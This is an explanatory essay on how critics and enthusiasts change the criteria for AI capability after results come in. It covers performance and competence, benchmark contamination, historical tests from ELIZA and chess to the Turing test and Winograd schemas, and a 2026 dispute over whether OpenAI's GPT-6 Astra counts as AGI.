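# Moving goalposts in judging AI capabilities, and what they cost forecasting

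## From a test result to a judgement about ability

Moving the goalposts means changing the conditions for success after somebody has met them. In artificial intelligence (AI), the accusation usually arises when a machine passes a test that people had treated as a sign of intelligence or a particular skill, and critics then object that the test never measured that ability or that the machine passed it in the wrong way. Sometimes the critics are only protecting an opinion, but sometimes they are right, because tests do have flaws and a surprising pass often prompts people to look for them. The difference matters because companies, governments and forecasters all rely on test results to judge what AI systems can do now and to estimate what later ones will do.

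A language model, which is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own, might score 80% on a hard accountancy exam. One observer concludes that it has the skill the exam tests in people. Another replies that the questions had been on the internet for years, with answers, and were in the model's training text. Both observers accept the score but disagree about what produced it.

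A test result leads to action in five steps. The first is the result itself, here 80%. The second is an explanation of the result, which may be skill, leaked answers, luck or some mixture. Third, people use the explanation to decide whether to credit the model with a capability. Fourth, that judgement informs a forecast, for instance that models will do a junior accountant's work within two years. Fifth, the forecast informs a decision: a firm stops hiring, a regulator drafts a rule, or a developer adds safeguards before release. The second observer's remark about the leak is a discount, meaning that it gives the result less weight as evidence of capability than its face value suggests. Discounts enter at the explanation step, and whether they do harm depends on how they affect the later forecasts and decisions.

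### The basic terms

The accountancy exam serves here as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) built a small benchmark from 414 multiple-choice problems in an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right, and the average person in their sample got 67%. These results cover only those 414 problems, whereas a capability is what a system can reliably do across a class of tasks, including tasks it has not met before. Being able to add any two whole numbers, for example, is a capability, and it requires more than getting fifty listed sums right.

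Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, for example because a developer's web crawl picked up a student forum page containing last year's exam and worked solutions. Memorisation is producing an answer by recalling stored text instead of working it out. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a giant lookup table of addition problems, which would return every sum in the table but could not solve a new one. A model can have had the answers in its training data and still work the problem out, though people often treat contamination and memorisation as the same thing.

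Generalisation is success on new cases that differ from those in training. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which models failed to generalise. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on records of taxi rides in Manhattan, and the models learned to predict the next turn of a route almost perfectly. Performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, and the street map they reconstructed from the models' predictions was full of impossible streets. The models' scores on ordinary routes would not have revealed these failures.

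Several things can contribute to a single score at once. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists language understanding, memorisation, the use of shortcuts and genuine reasoning as ingredients of one accuracy figure on a fixed test. In the accountancy case, leaked questions, real ability and other factors such as shortcuts could all have contributed to the score, so both observers could be partly right.

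Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between performance and competence in linguistics in 1965. Performance is what a system does on one occasion, and competence is the underlying ability. In Millière and Rathkopf's examples, a student who cheats performs well without competence, and one who panics performs badly despite knowing the material. For machines, they define competence without referring to knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines competence more simply as possessing a capability, and performance as successfully displaying it.

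Psychologists who study infants and animals have used the distinction for decades. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes two cases with opposite results. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But they stare longer at puppet shows in which an object floats without support, which suggests that they expected it to fall and that they drop toys because their hands are clumsy. Chimpanzees might have failed to speak only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it more credible that he lacked the underlying ability.

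Millière and Rathkopf observe that language model researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence almost exclusively to good results, to warn that a pass need not mean competence, and seldom to bad ones. Van Duijn and colleagues hold that neither passing nor failing a single test settles whether a model has a capacity.

### Three questions about a changed criterion

From here on, a "goalpost shift" means that someone states a criterion in advance, a system meets it, and people then replace it without independent evidence that the test was flawed. A "justified revision" means that people replace a criterion because evidence shows that a system could meet it without having the capability it was meant to measure.

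A made-up example shows how much a judgement about ability depends on the evidence. In January a critic writes that a score of 75% on a certain 200-question exam would show that a model can do the reasoning the exam requires. In June a model gets 160 questions right, or 80%. The critic now asks for a new exam on the same syllabus, with 200 unpublished questions.

A critic shifts the goalposts by replacing a criterion only because a machine has met it. In such a case, the criterion was in place before the model met it, and nobody has found anything wrong with the exam.

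Suppose instead that a researcher has found 120 of the 200 questions, with answers, on a website in the training data. The model got 114 of those right (95%), but only 46 of the other 80 (57.5%). With 80 questions, chance could move the second figure by about 11 points either way, which would still leave it below 75%. If the critic asks for the same new exam in this case, the request is a justified revision.

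In an intermediate case, the 120 questions leaked, but the model got 96 of them right and 64 of the other 80, which is 80% of each group. If the two groups are about equally difficult, the score does not depend on the leak. A critic who only points to the website with the leaked questions has found a flaw in the exam but has not explained why the model passed.

The new exam is the same in every version, and it may well be better than the old one. The first version is a goalpost shift because the critic withdraws credit for the old result. The critic could have conceded that the model met the January criterion, perhaps sooner than expected, and then proposed something harder. That is common and reasonable. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists several well-known benchmarks that acquired successors within two years, including SWE-Bench, a test of programming,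 and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Replacing a benchmark because scores have neared its maximum is routine maintenance, as long as the earlier scores keep whatever credit they had earned.

In practice, the answer to the first of the three questions is often no. The worst case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) proposes a way to judge claims that AGI has arrived, and it rates one family of definitions, those based on task output, poorly. These definitions don't specify a set of tasks or a condition for success. They also don't say which humans are the standard, so a claimant can choose them after seeing how the machine performed, and anyone can revise the task list afterwards without following a set procedure. Such a definition sets no goalposts that could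 be moved, and nobody can be shown to have been wrong under it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to designing safety tests, recommends agreeing on capability thresholds while designing the evaluation rather than debating them while it runs. Disagreement at the design stage does much less harm than a dispute over an existing result.

When a criterion is loosely worded, it can be hard to tell whether the system met it. If the January critic didn't say how many attempts the model would get at each question, and the model needed ten, two honest people can disagree about whether it passed.

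Most of the disagreement is about independent evidence, and there is a serious case that asking for it sets the bar too high. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that sometimes we can discover that a goal was incomplete only by reaching it. Programmers built decent chess programs that didn't think, although people had assumed that a computer would have to master thinking to play chess, because every chess player they knew could think. The essay makes the same point about the Advanced Placement biology exam, a university-level exam for American school pupils. GPT-4 showed that shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge were enough for a top mark, which almost anyone would have expected to require substantial reasoning.

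The chess half of this is persuasive, and it passes the test of independence because the evidence that the programs lacked general intelligence did not come from their victories. Their method was a search through possible moves, which anyone could inspect and which plainly did not carry over to other work. The biology half is weaker as it stands. The claim that GPT-4 reasoned shallowly is about how it got its mark, and although a pass can be a reason to look for a flaw, it is not evidence of one. That evidence could come from a sharp drop in marks on fresh questions that need more reasoning but no more knowledge, for example, or from the model's internal workings. Van Duijn and colleagues rank evidence from interventions on a model's internals as the strongest kind for claims about cognitive abilities, but say there is still little of it.

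General suspicion of benchmarks is not enough to judge a particular result either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contamination, saturation (scores so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates systems) and the pressure to optimise for the test as structural problems that will eventually undermine any fixed evaluation. That may be true, and it is a good reason to check each result. But it applies equally to every result, so it gives no basis for deciding which ones to discount, or by how much.

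### Crediting too much and crediting too little

Observers can credit a program with too much ability or too little. The classic case of crediting too much is *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist using very simple rules. It scanned the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence with a template and put the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it matched "you" and "me", took the words between them and printed "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it replied with an empty remark or something from earlier in the conversation.

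The therapist's role also helped ELIZA seem to understand. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Users of the program made the same assumption and so supplied the understanding themselves. Weizenbaum reported that some were very hard to convince that they had not been talking to a human. People now use the term "ELIZA effect" for reading far more understanding into a program's output than the program has. Weizenbaum's criterion for understanding was the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one is told. ELIZA, which threw away nearly all of its input, had no means of doing this.

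People who hype AI make the same mistake on a larger scale. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) describes the usual reasoning: benchmark scores have risen steeply with models such as GPT-4 and o3, so the models must be growing more capable across a wide range of real work. The article rejects this inference, citing tests with deliberately tricky inputs and studies of models' internals as evidence against robust competence. That evidence concerns the models of its time, and the conclusion could still be true even if the usual reasoning for it is poor.

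The opposite error is to credit a system with too little ability. One form is the AI effect, the long-standing tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Another is what the computer scientist Samuel Bowman named underclaiming, scholarly claims that understate what current systems can do. Weizenbaum described the mechanism of the AI effect on the first page of the same paper. Once somebody explains a program in plain language, it stops seeming magical, the observer thinks "I could have written that", and the program moves from the shelf marked intelligent to the one for curios. This was fair to ELIZA, because the explanation showed that the program could not draw conclusions. But every program can in principle be explained, so if an explanation were enough to rule out intelligence, no machine could ever count as intelligent, whatever it could do.

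Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for a related habit, treating any difference between a model's method and the human one as proof that the model lacks real competence. Their counterexample is a network that has learned a general procedure for addition, though not the one people use. They count the network as competent because its procedure works on new sums. The lookup table fails because it cannot go beyond its entries. On this view, a success should be judged by how far it extends, not by whether the method resembles human thinking.

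Dreyfuss and Raux found that the same mental habit leads people to give an AI too much credit in some cases and too little in others. They paid people to predict how ChatGPT would do on school mathematics problems, showed them one success or failure, and then asked for the prediction again. Subjects raised their estimates more after a success on a problem that humans find hard, and cut them more after a failure on one that humans find easy. This is a sensible way to judge a person but not ChatGPT 3.5, whose results on these problems had no correlation with human difficulty. In a second experiment, subjects assigned tasks to a human or to the AI sixty times, saw the outcomes, and then chose who should do a final batch. The best choice was to use the AI only for the problems that people found hard. Yet 34% gave it the whole batch when it had a name and a chatty manner, against 15% when the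 experimenters presented it as a black box. People are therefore likely to give an AI too much credit after it passes a hard professional exam, and too little after it makes a mistake in simple arithmetic.

### From discounts to forecasts

People do explain results away, sometimes without good reason, but none of this shows that forecasts of AI have become less accurate. A forecast can be accurate even if the explanation of a result is bad. The second observer may attribute the 80% to leaked answers and still expect models to have the skill within two years, because of trends in computing power or results on other tests. The observer may also be right to discount the score, which would improve the forecast. Someone who gives too little credit for exam scores may give too much for a fluent conversation, so the mistakes partly cancel.

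To show that discounting test results damages forecasts, one would need dated forecasts, their outcomes, and a record of how the forecasters had treated earlier results. Those who discounted most heavily would have to have predicted slower progress than occurred, and to have missed by more than people who saw the same results and discounted them less. Dreyfuss and Raux provide partial evidence, because they measured beliefs and choices directly. But their subjects were predicting how an existing chatbot would do on another school problem, which is much easier than predicting what its successors will be able to do.

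## Criteria for machine intelligence that were met and then replaced

People who complain about moving goalposts in AI usually describe a critic who says only a thinking being could do some task, then names another task once a machine does it. In several famous cases the dated original text survives, so readers can check whether this happened. The answer depends on whether somebody stated the criterion beforehand, whether a system met it, and whether the people who dropped it had evidence that it was flawed, other than the machine's success.

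### Sonnets and "various disabilities"

In his lecture *The mind of mechanical man*, the neurosurgeon Jefferson (1949) said what a machine would have to do before he would agree that it equals a brain. It would have to produce a sonnet or a concerto out of thoughts and feelings it had, "not by the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had done so. An outsider can check whether a machine has produced a sonnet, but Jefferson gave no way to check whether it had the required thoughts, feelings and awareness.

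The mathematician Alan Turing replied to Jefferson the following year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He argued that if only felt emotion counts, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same standard would leave each of us unsure that other people think, but hardly anyone wants to conclude that he alone does, so we politely assume that everybody thinks. Turing proposed asking the machine follow-up questions, as examiners do to find out whether a pupil has understood something or learned it parrot fashion. In his imagined oral exam, the examiner suggests changing the summer's day in the first line of a sonnet to a spring day, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. A winter's day would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that Jefferson would be impressed by a machine that could consistently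 answer like this.

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery tested the half of the criterion that outsiders can check. They had ChatGPT-3.5 write poems in the style of well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath. According to Smithsonian Magazine, each of 1,634 readers saw ten poems, five by one poet and five by the chatbot imitating that poet. The readers identified the authorship correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and took the machine's poems for human work more often than the real ones. They also rated the machine's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. The computer scientist Ernest Davis published a reply eight days later, titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

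Porter and Machery's own findings support a demand like Davis's, that the poems should satisfy experts, though it may seem new because it came after the machine had satisfied other readers. None of the readers in their experiments were experts. They may have preferred the machine's poems because these were simpler, and mistaken the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. If so, the test partly rewarded being easy to read, and asking for better-informed judges is a justified revision. Nobody has shown that a machine meets Jefferson's full criterion, so nobody has had to replace it. In a 1960 postscript, Jefferson recalled Turing saying that a machine would soon write a sonnet that another computer might enjoy, though the readers who enjoyed the machine's verse in Porter and Machery's experiments were people.

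Turing also collected claims of the form "you will never be able to make a machine do X", under the heading of "various disabilities". His examples included having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He noticed that people seldom gave reasons for these claims, and guessed that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, had very little storage and each did one narrow job.

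Machines have since done some of these things. Language models use words properly, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Judging whether a machine enjoys strawberries, however, again raises the question of what a machine feels. Any single X can serve as a criterion if someone words it carefully enough, but the list as a whole cannot, because a critic can add a new entry whenever a machine does something on it and so never has to admit a mistake.

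### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also linked chess to intelligence in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess, if one ever existed, would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

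In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters.

Hofstadter had already conceded by then, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in February 1996, in a match it went on to lose. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

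Newell, Shaw and Simon stated their criterion in advance, and a machine met it. People had a good independent reason to drop it, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. Hofstadter forecast what a champion program would be like, so nobody needed a theory of thinking to see that he was wrong. He handled the error well by saying openly what he had got wrong.

A forecaster could have concluded from Deep Blue either that general intelligence was closer than people had thought or that chess was easier. Hofstadter correctly concluded that chess was easier, but he didn't change his view of general intelligence. In 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was "cluelessly clueless". He had asked it, for example, when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it had given a date. In an interview the next year he said that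 some of his core beliefs were collapsing, that the acceleration of progress had caught him completely off guard, and that he feared AI would soon eclipse humanity. He was reacting to the speed of progress in many areas, whereas the chess result had concerned a single skill.

### The Turing test

Turing based his criterion on a party game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He regarded success as sufficient for his purposes but not necessary, since a machine might think in a way unlike a person's and be identified because of it.

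In 1950 Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Many people have since treated this forecast as the pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot had passed the Turing test because 33% of the judges took it for a human. The chatbot posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and its ignorance. The organisers had lowered Turing's bar, because his criterion was that the machine do as well as a human impostor, and nobody had measured how well a human impostor would do.

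Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a more demanding version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the human. If interrogators couldn't tell the two apart, they would choose the program half the time. The 284 participants were students at the University of California San Diego and people recruited online. When the models were instructed to play a particular kind of young, slangy person, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Without a persona, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama 3.1. Interrogators chose Weizenbaum's ELIZA, included as a baseline, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, also without a persona, 21% of the time.

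Jones and Bergen wrote that the test measures how humanlike a system is and does not measure intelligence directly, and they did not claim to have found a thinking machine. They also pointed out that systems that pass could stand in for people in short conversations without anyone noticing, which has obvious uses in fraud and customer service. Someone who refuses to call GPT-4.5 intelligent should still give it full credit for being able to do this.

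Rejecting the Turing test after a machine has passed it is a goalpost shift only if the critic accepted the test beforehand. Philosophers had raised objections long before any machine passed. In 1980 John Searle described a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. The following year Ned Block imagined a machine that finds every reply in an enormous stored table of possible conversations. A critic who agreed with them in 1981 has not shifted the goalposts. The experiment adds independent evidence against the five-minute version of the test, because nearly a quarter of interrogators chose a program from 1966 over a living person, and because a paragraph of instructions on how to act doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. But anyone who cited the Turing test as a real hurdle until 2024, and dropped it in 2025 without mentioning such problems, did shift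 the goalposts.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Around 2025, people still disputed that machines could think, even though machines were passing his test.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 to replace the Turing test, because he thought chatbots could do well in it through evasion and jokes. The challenge consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", it refers to the suitcase. People find this easy because they know about objects and containers. Grammar alone gives no answer, and Levesque expected word statistics to be little help because the two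 sentences are almost identical. He, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern suggested, as the strongest form of their claim, that anything that answered a series of such questions correctly was very probably thinking in the full sense in which people think.

In a 2016 contest based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the best program scored 58%, where guessing would score roughly 50%. By 2019, several language models had passed 90%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis and Morgenstern, with Vid Kocijan, Gary Marcus and Thomas Lukasiewicz, conceded that machines had largely overcome the challenge as originally formulated. They added that flaws in the questions might account for part of the success.

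Other researchers had already found some of these flaws. Simple word association was enough to answer 37 of the 273 questions in the standard set. For example, if a question asks whether lions or zebras are predators, the word "predators" is more closely associated with lions. In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande, a much larger set, and used an algorithm to filter out questions with such associations. The best model scored about 90% on the old questions but 79% on the new ones, on which people scored 94%.

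That gap made it reasonable to discount the 90%, and the designers were justified in changing their minds. They also said plainly that machines had beaten the test, though two of them had good reason to defend it. But the evidence for the discount was soon out of date. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, so critics who still pointed to word association needed newer evidence.

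### The AGI dispute of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era". He was giving his own judgment, not announcing a test result. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), he said that AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of in the one big moment he had originally predicted, and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that he left readers to decide for themselves, then added, "I think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived.

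Fortune (2026) noted that Astra had trained on Nvidia's chips and that Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say this. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's other complaint, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The missing definition is the more serious complaint, because an incentive is a reason to check a claim but doesn't make it false.

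Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His prediction is probably safe, but it would make a poor criterion for machine intelligence. Nobody can finish checking everything an eight-year-old can do, and a single odd failure would be enough to deny the label to a system that did most of the world's office work.

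Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, attacked OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. Someone could answer those questions in writing before a test, but OpenAI hadn't, and Johnson concluded that no definition was stable enough to judge Astra against. She and Walsh both warned against inferring general intelligence from scores on particular tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, on whose puzzle benchmark Astra had scored close to the maximum under one of two test set-ups, agreed in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the result did not establish AGI. The foundation had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, so it had not changed its standard.

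Other observers did apply definitions to Astra. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, went through six and settled on "proto-AGI". Forrester, a consultancy, used criteria it had published in August 2025. Several researchers explained what they mean by "AGI" in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article published two weeks after the launch. Their verdicts differ, though they had much the same evidence.

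| What counts as AGI | Who applied it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Being generally smarter than humans | Brockman, in The Next Web | Astra qualifies |
| Acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | ARC Prize | Meaningful progress, but no claim of AGI |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Bauschard, using OpenAI's charter | Public evidence doesn't show it |
| Learning skills, collaborating and building tools in pursuit of goals | Forrester | Astra qualifies, barely |
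| Handling an open-ended range of tasks through language | Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, in Musser | Earlier language models already qualified |
| Learning and reasoning better than people do, from far less reading | Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer, in Musser | Today's systems don't qualify |

Better data on Astra would not resolve most of these disagreements, because the definitions measure different things. Someone who counts the tasks a system can do will be impressed by a model that has read the whole internet, while someone who measures how much a system learns from each page will consider its need for so much reading a weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* found a similar pattern for the systems of 2024 and 2025. It used five families of definitions to assess the claim that these systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive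 tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family was inconclusive because there was no evidence on whether machines had replaced labour. The paper's author did all the scoring alone, so the results illustrate the disagreement but do not measure it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition that produces a numerical score. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult, and gives a weight of 10% to each of ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a critical weakness in long-term memory storage. The equal weights are debatable, since an assistant that can't remember yesterday may be useless for some jobs and perfectly good for others. But the weights were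 set before Astra existed, so anyone can apply the method to a later model and get a score that the model's makers did not choose.

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that the whole exercise is misguided. It says that the term has no precise meaning and refers to no particular technology that is about to arrive, and that people define it to suit their own business or ideology. It points out that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, admitted he had no pithy definition, while a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. The disagreement over Astra supports the paper's point about the word. If "AGI" has no fixed referent, a claim that it has or has not arrived is empty until the speaker defines it.

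Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. That is a claim about capability, and the vagueness of "AGI" doesn't support it. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas answers this claim by arguing that predicting the next word well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters this single task can take on others that nobody trained it for. Researchers can test his argument by giving models new tasks, regardless of what anyone calls the result.

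### Enthusiasts who lowered the bar

Both critics and people who claim that AGI has arrived change the conditions for it. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a test of AGI to Huang: whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fridman asked when this might happen and suggested a range of five to twenty years. "I think it's now," said Huang, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Few researchers would accept the test, because a company can succeed with a small part of the range of human skills. In September, Huang credited Astra with bringing AGI, although he had said in March that he thought it was already here. TechSpot observed that this was his second such announcement of the year and that he based it on different grounds from the first.

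OpenAI's case is less blatant. Its charter sets the demanding condition that highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman spoke of an "era" instead of producing evidence that Astra met this condition. People may recognise an era only in retrospect, so his claim is very hard to disprove. Bauschard also reports that OpenAI's old contractual trigger for AGI no longer exists, and that Brockman called AGI more of a mission or a spiritual concept. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here. OpenAI set aside its criterion before anybody had shown that a system met it, which is the reverse of the critics' error.

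Forrester deserves more credit, because it published its criteria thirteen months before it applied them. But the first of its four stages requires only that a system work effectively within a specific domain, under close supervision. That is a useful description of a product, but it loses most of the meaning of "general". Forrester accuses sceptics of stretching the definition towards superintelligence, and it names Marcus. He helped to develop the definition in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, then pointed to ten requirements from a bet. The accusation would be fair if Marcus had drawn up those requirements after seeing what Astra could do.

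The general charge that the goalposts have moved is partly true. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the idea of AGI, remarked that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster. This doesn't work as an argument against human-level intelligence, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can do, and nothing more, would be at human level. His other complaint, that the model lacks a creative spark, is a better one if he can say what would count as having it.

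### Why criteria move

In *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote that every time somebody worked out how to make a computer do something, such as play good draughts, a chorus of critics said that it wasn't thinking. In *Wired* in 2002, the roboticist Rodney Brooks blamed the loss of mystery that Weizenbaum had described, saying that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, people call it just a computation. In his 1979 book, which also contains the failed chess prediction, Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a shorter version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Turing had noticed the same reaction before there were any successes to explain away. He wrote that describing how a machine might do one of the things it supposedly can't do makes little impression, because people think that any mechanical method must be "rather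 base".

Another possible cause is pride. Turing remarked that we like to believe humans are in some way superior to the rest of creation, and that this feeling is probably strongest in intellectual people, who value thinking most. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a related idea in *The AI Effect* (2023), which reports five studies with 5,111 participants. They sorted twenty human traits into those people think AI shares, such as using logic or language, and those people see as distinctively human, such as having a personality or beliefs. According to Stanford's business school, where Monin teaches, about 800 people in the main experiment read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who read about AI rated distinctive traits, such as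 morality and relationships, as more essential than the tree readers did.

Because participants were randomly assigned articles, the difference is good evidence that reading about AI changed the ratings. It is weaker evidence that people move the goalposts for machine intelligence. The participants rated what makes someone human, not what makes something intelligent, and none had named a test that a machine then passed. A person can consistently believe that language shows intelligence and that kindness matters more to being human. The effect may also fade with familiarity. In their account for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who routinely use AI tools still feel threatened by them.

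Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, trace a long Western tradition, from Aristotle through medieval logic teaching to written intelligence tests, in which speech and reason separate humans from animals. Critics who wanted a hard test for machines picked from the same list, and computers turned out to handle words and logic rather well. Pothos and Widdows now see the remaining limits of chatbots in their lack of a body and their apparent lack of awareness. Animals have bodies and awareness, so people are now distinguishing themselves from machines by traits they share with animals. Turing deliberately left bodies out of his test because he didn't think a machine should be penalized for failing to shine in a beauty competition. Adding them back changes the criterion, and justifying that change would require naming an intellectual task that a system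 without a body can't do.

A revision can be correct even when all these causes are at work. A critic may drop a test out of pride and still be right about its flaws. Chess is the clearest case. In people, skill at chess goes together with the ability to learn other difficult things, but Deep Blue showed that a machine can have the skill without that ability. Revising a test to account for this discovery about intelligence makes it a better test.

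People sometimes apply this defence too broadly. It worked for chess because Deep Blue visibly failed at everything else, but current models don't fail that way. Axios describes an OpenAI demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. This breadth doesn't prove that Astra is generally intelligent, and companies choose their own demonstrations. But anyone who wants to set aside Astra's successes needs evidence about how it achieved them, not just a comparison to a chess computer.

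## Contamination: how leaked test questions are found and how much they raise scores

The most common argument against a model's success is that the test questions leaked into its training data. Researchers can check this claim, and they have measured how often leaks happen and how many points they add. Leaks added nothing in some experiments and produced almost the whole score in others. The effect depends mainly on how many copies of the questions were in the training data, at what stage of training they appeared, and whether the model could have answered the questions without the leak.

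### How test questions get into training data

Most leaks are probably accidents, because developers collect training text from much of the public web, where researchers also publish their benchmarks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that store benchmark problems next to their official solutions. SWE-bench takes its programming tasks from real bugs in public software, so a model's developer may have collected both the bug report and the fix even before anyone turned them into a test question.

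Developers usually try to delete exact copies of test questions from training data, but indirect leaks are harder to catch. Those listed in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) include paraphrases, fragments of solutions, records of discussions, and training text generated by other models. For example, a forum thread about last year's contest can contain the method and the answer without quoting the problem.

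In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such rewordings in the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model. They counted a training item as a "semantic duplicate" if it posed the same underlying task as a test item in different words. A program picked out the closest matches, and a second language model judged which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. They probably missed some duplicates, because they searched all of the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the much larger amount of text from the first stage.

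Some of these duplicates are hard to call leaks. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained the same exercise in other words. This is a standard exercise, and a student who has practised it hasn't cheated. Such practice is fair if the test is meant to show whether a model can write common short programs, but it means a correct answer is no longer good evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

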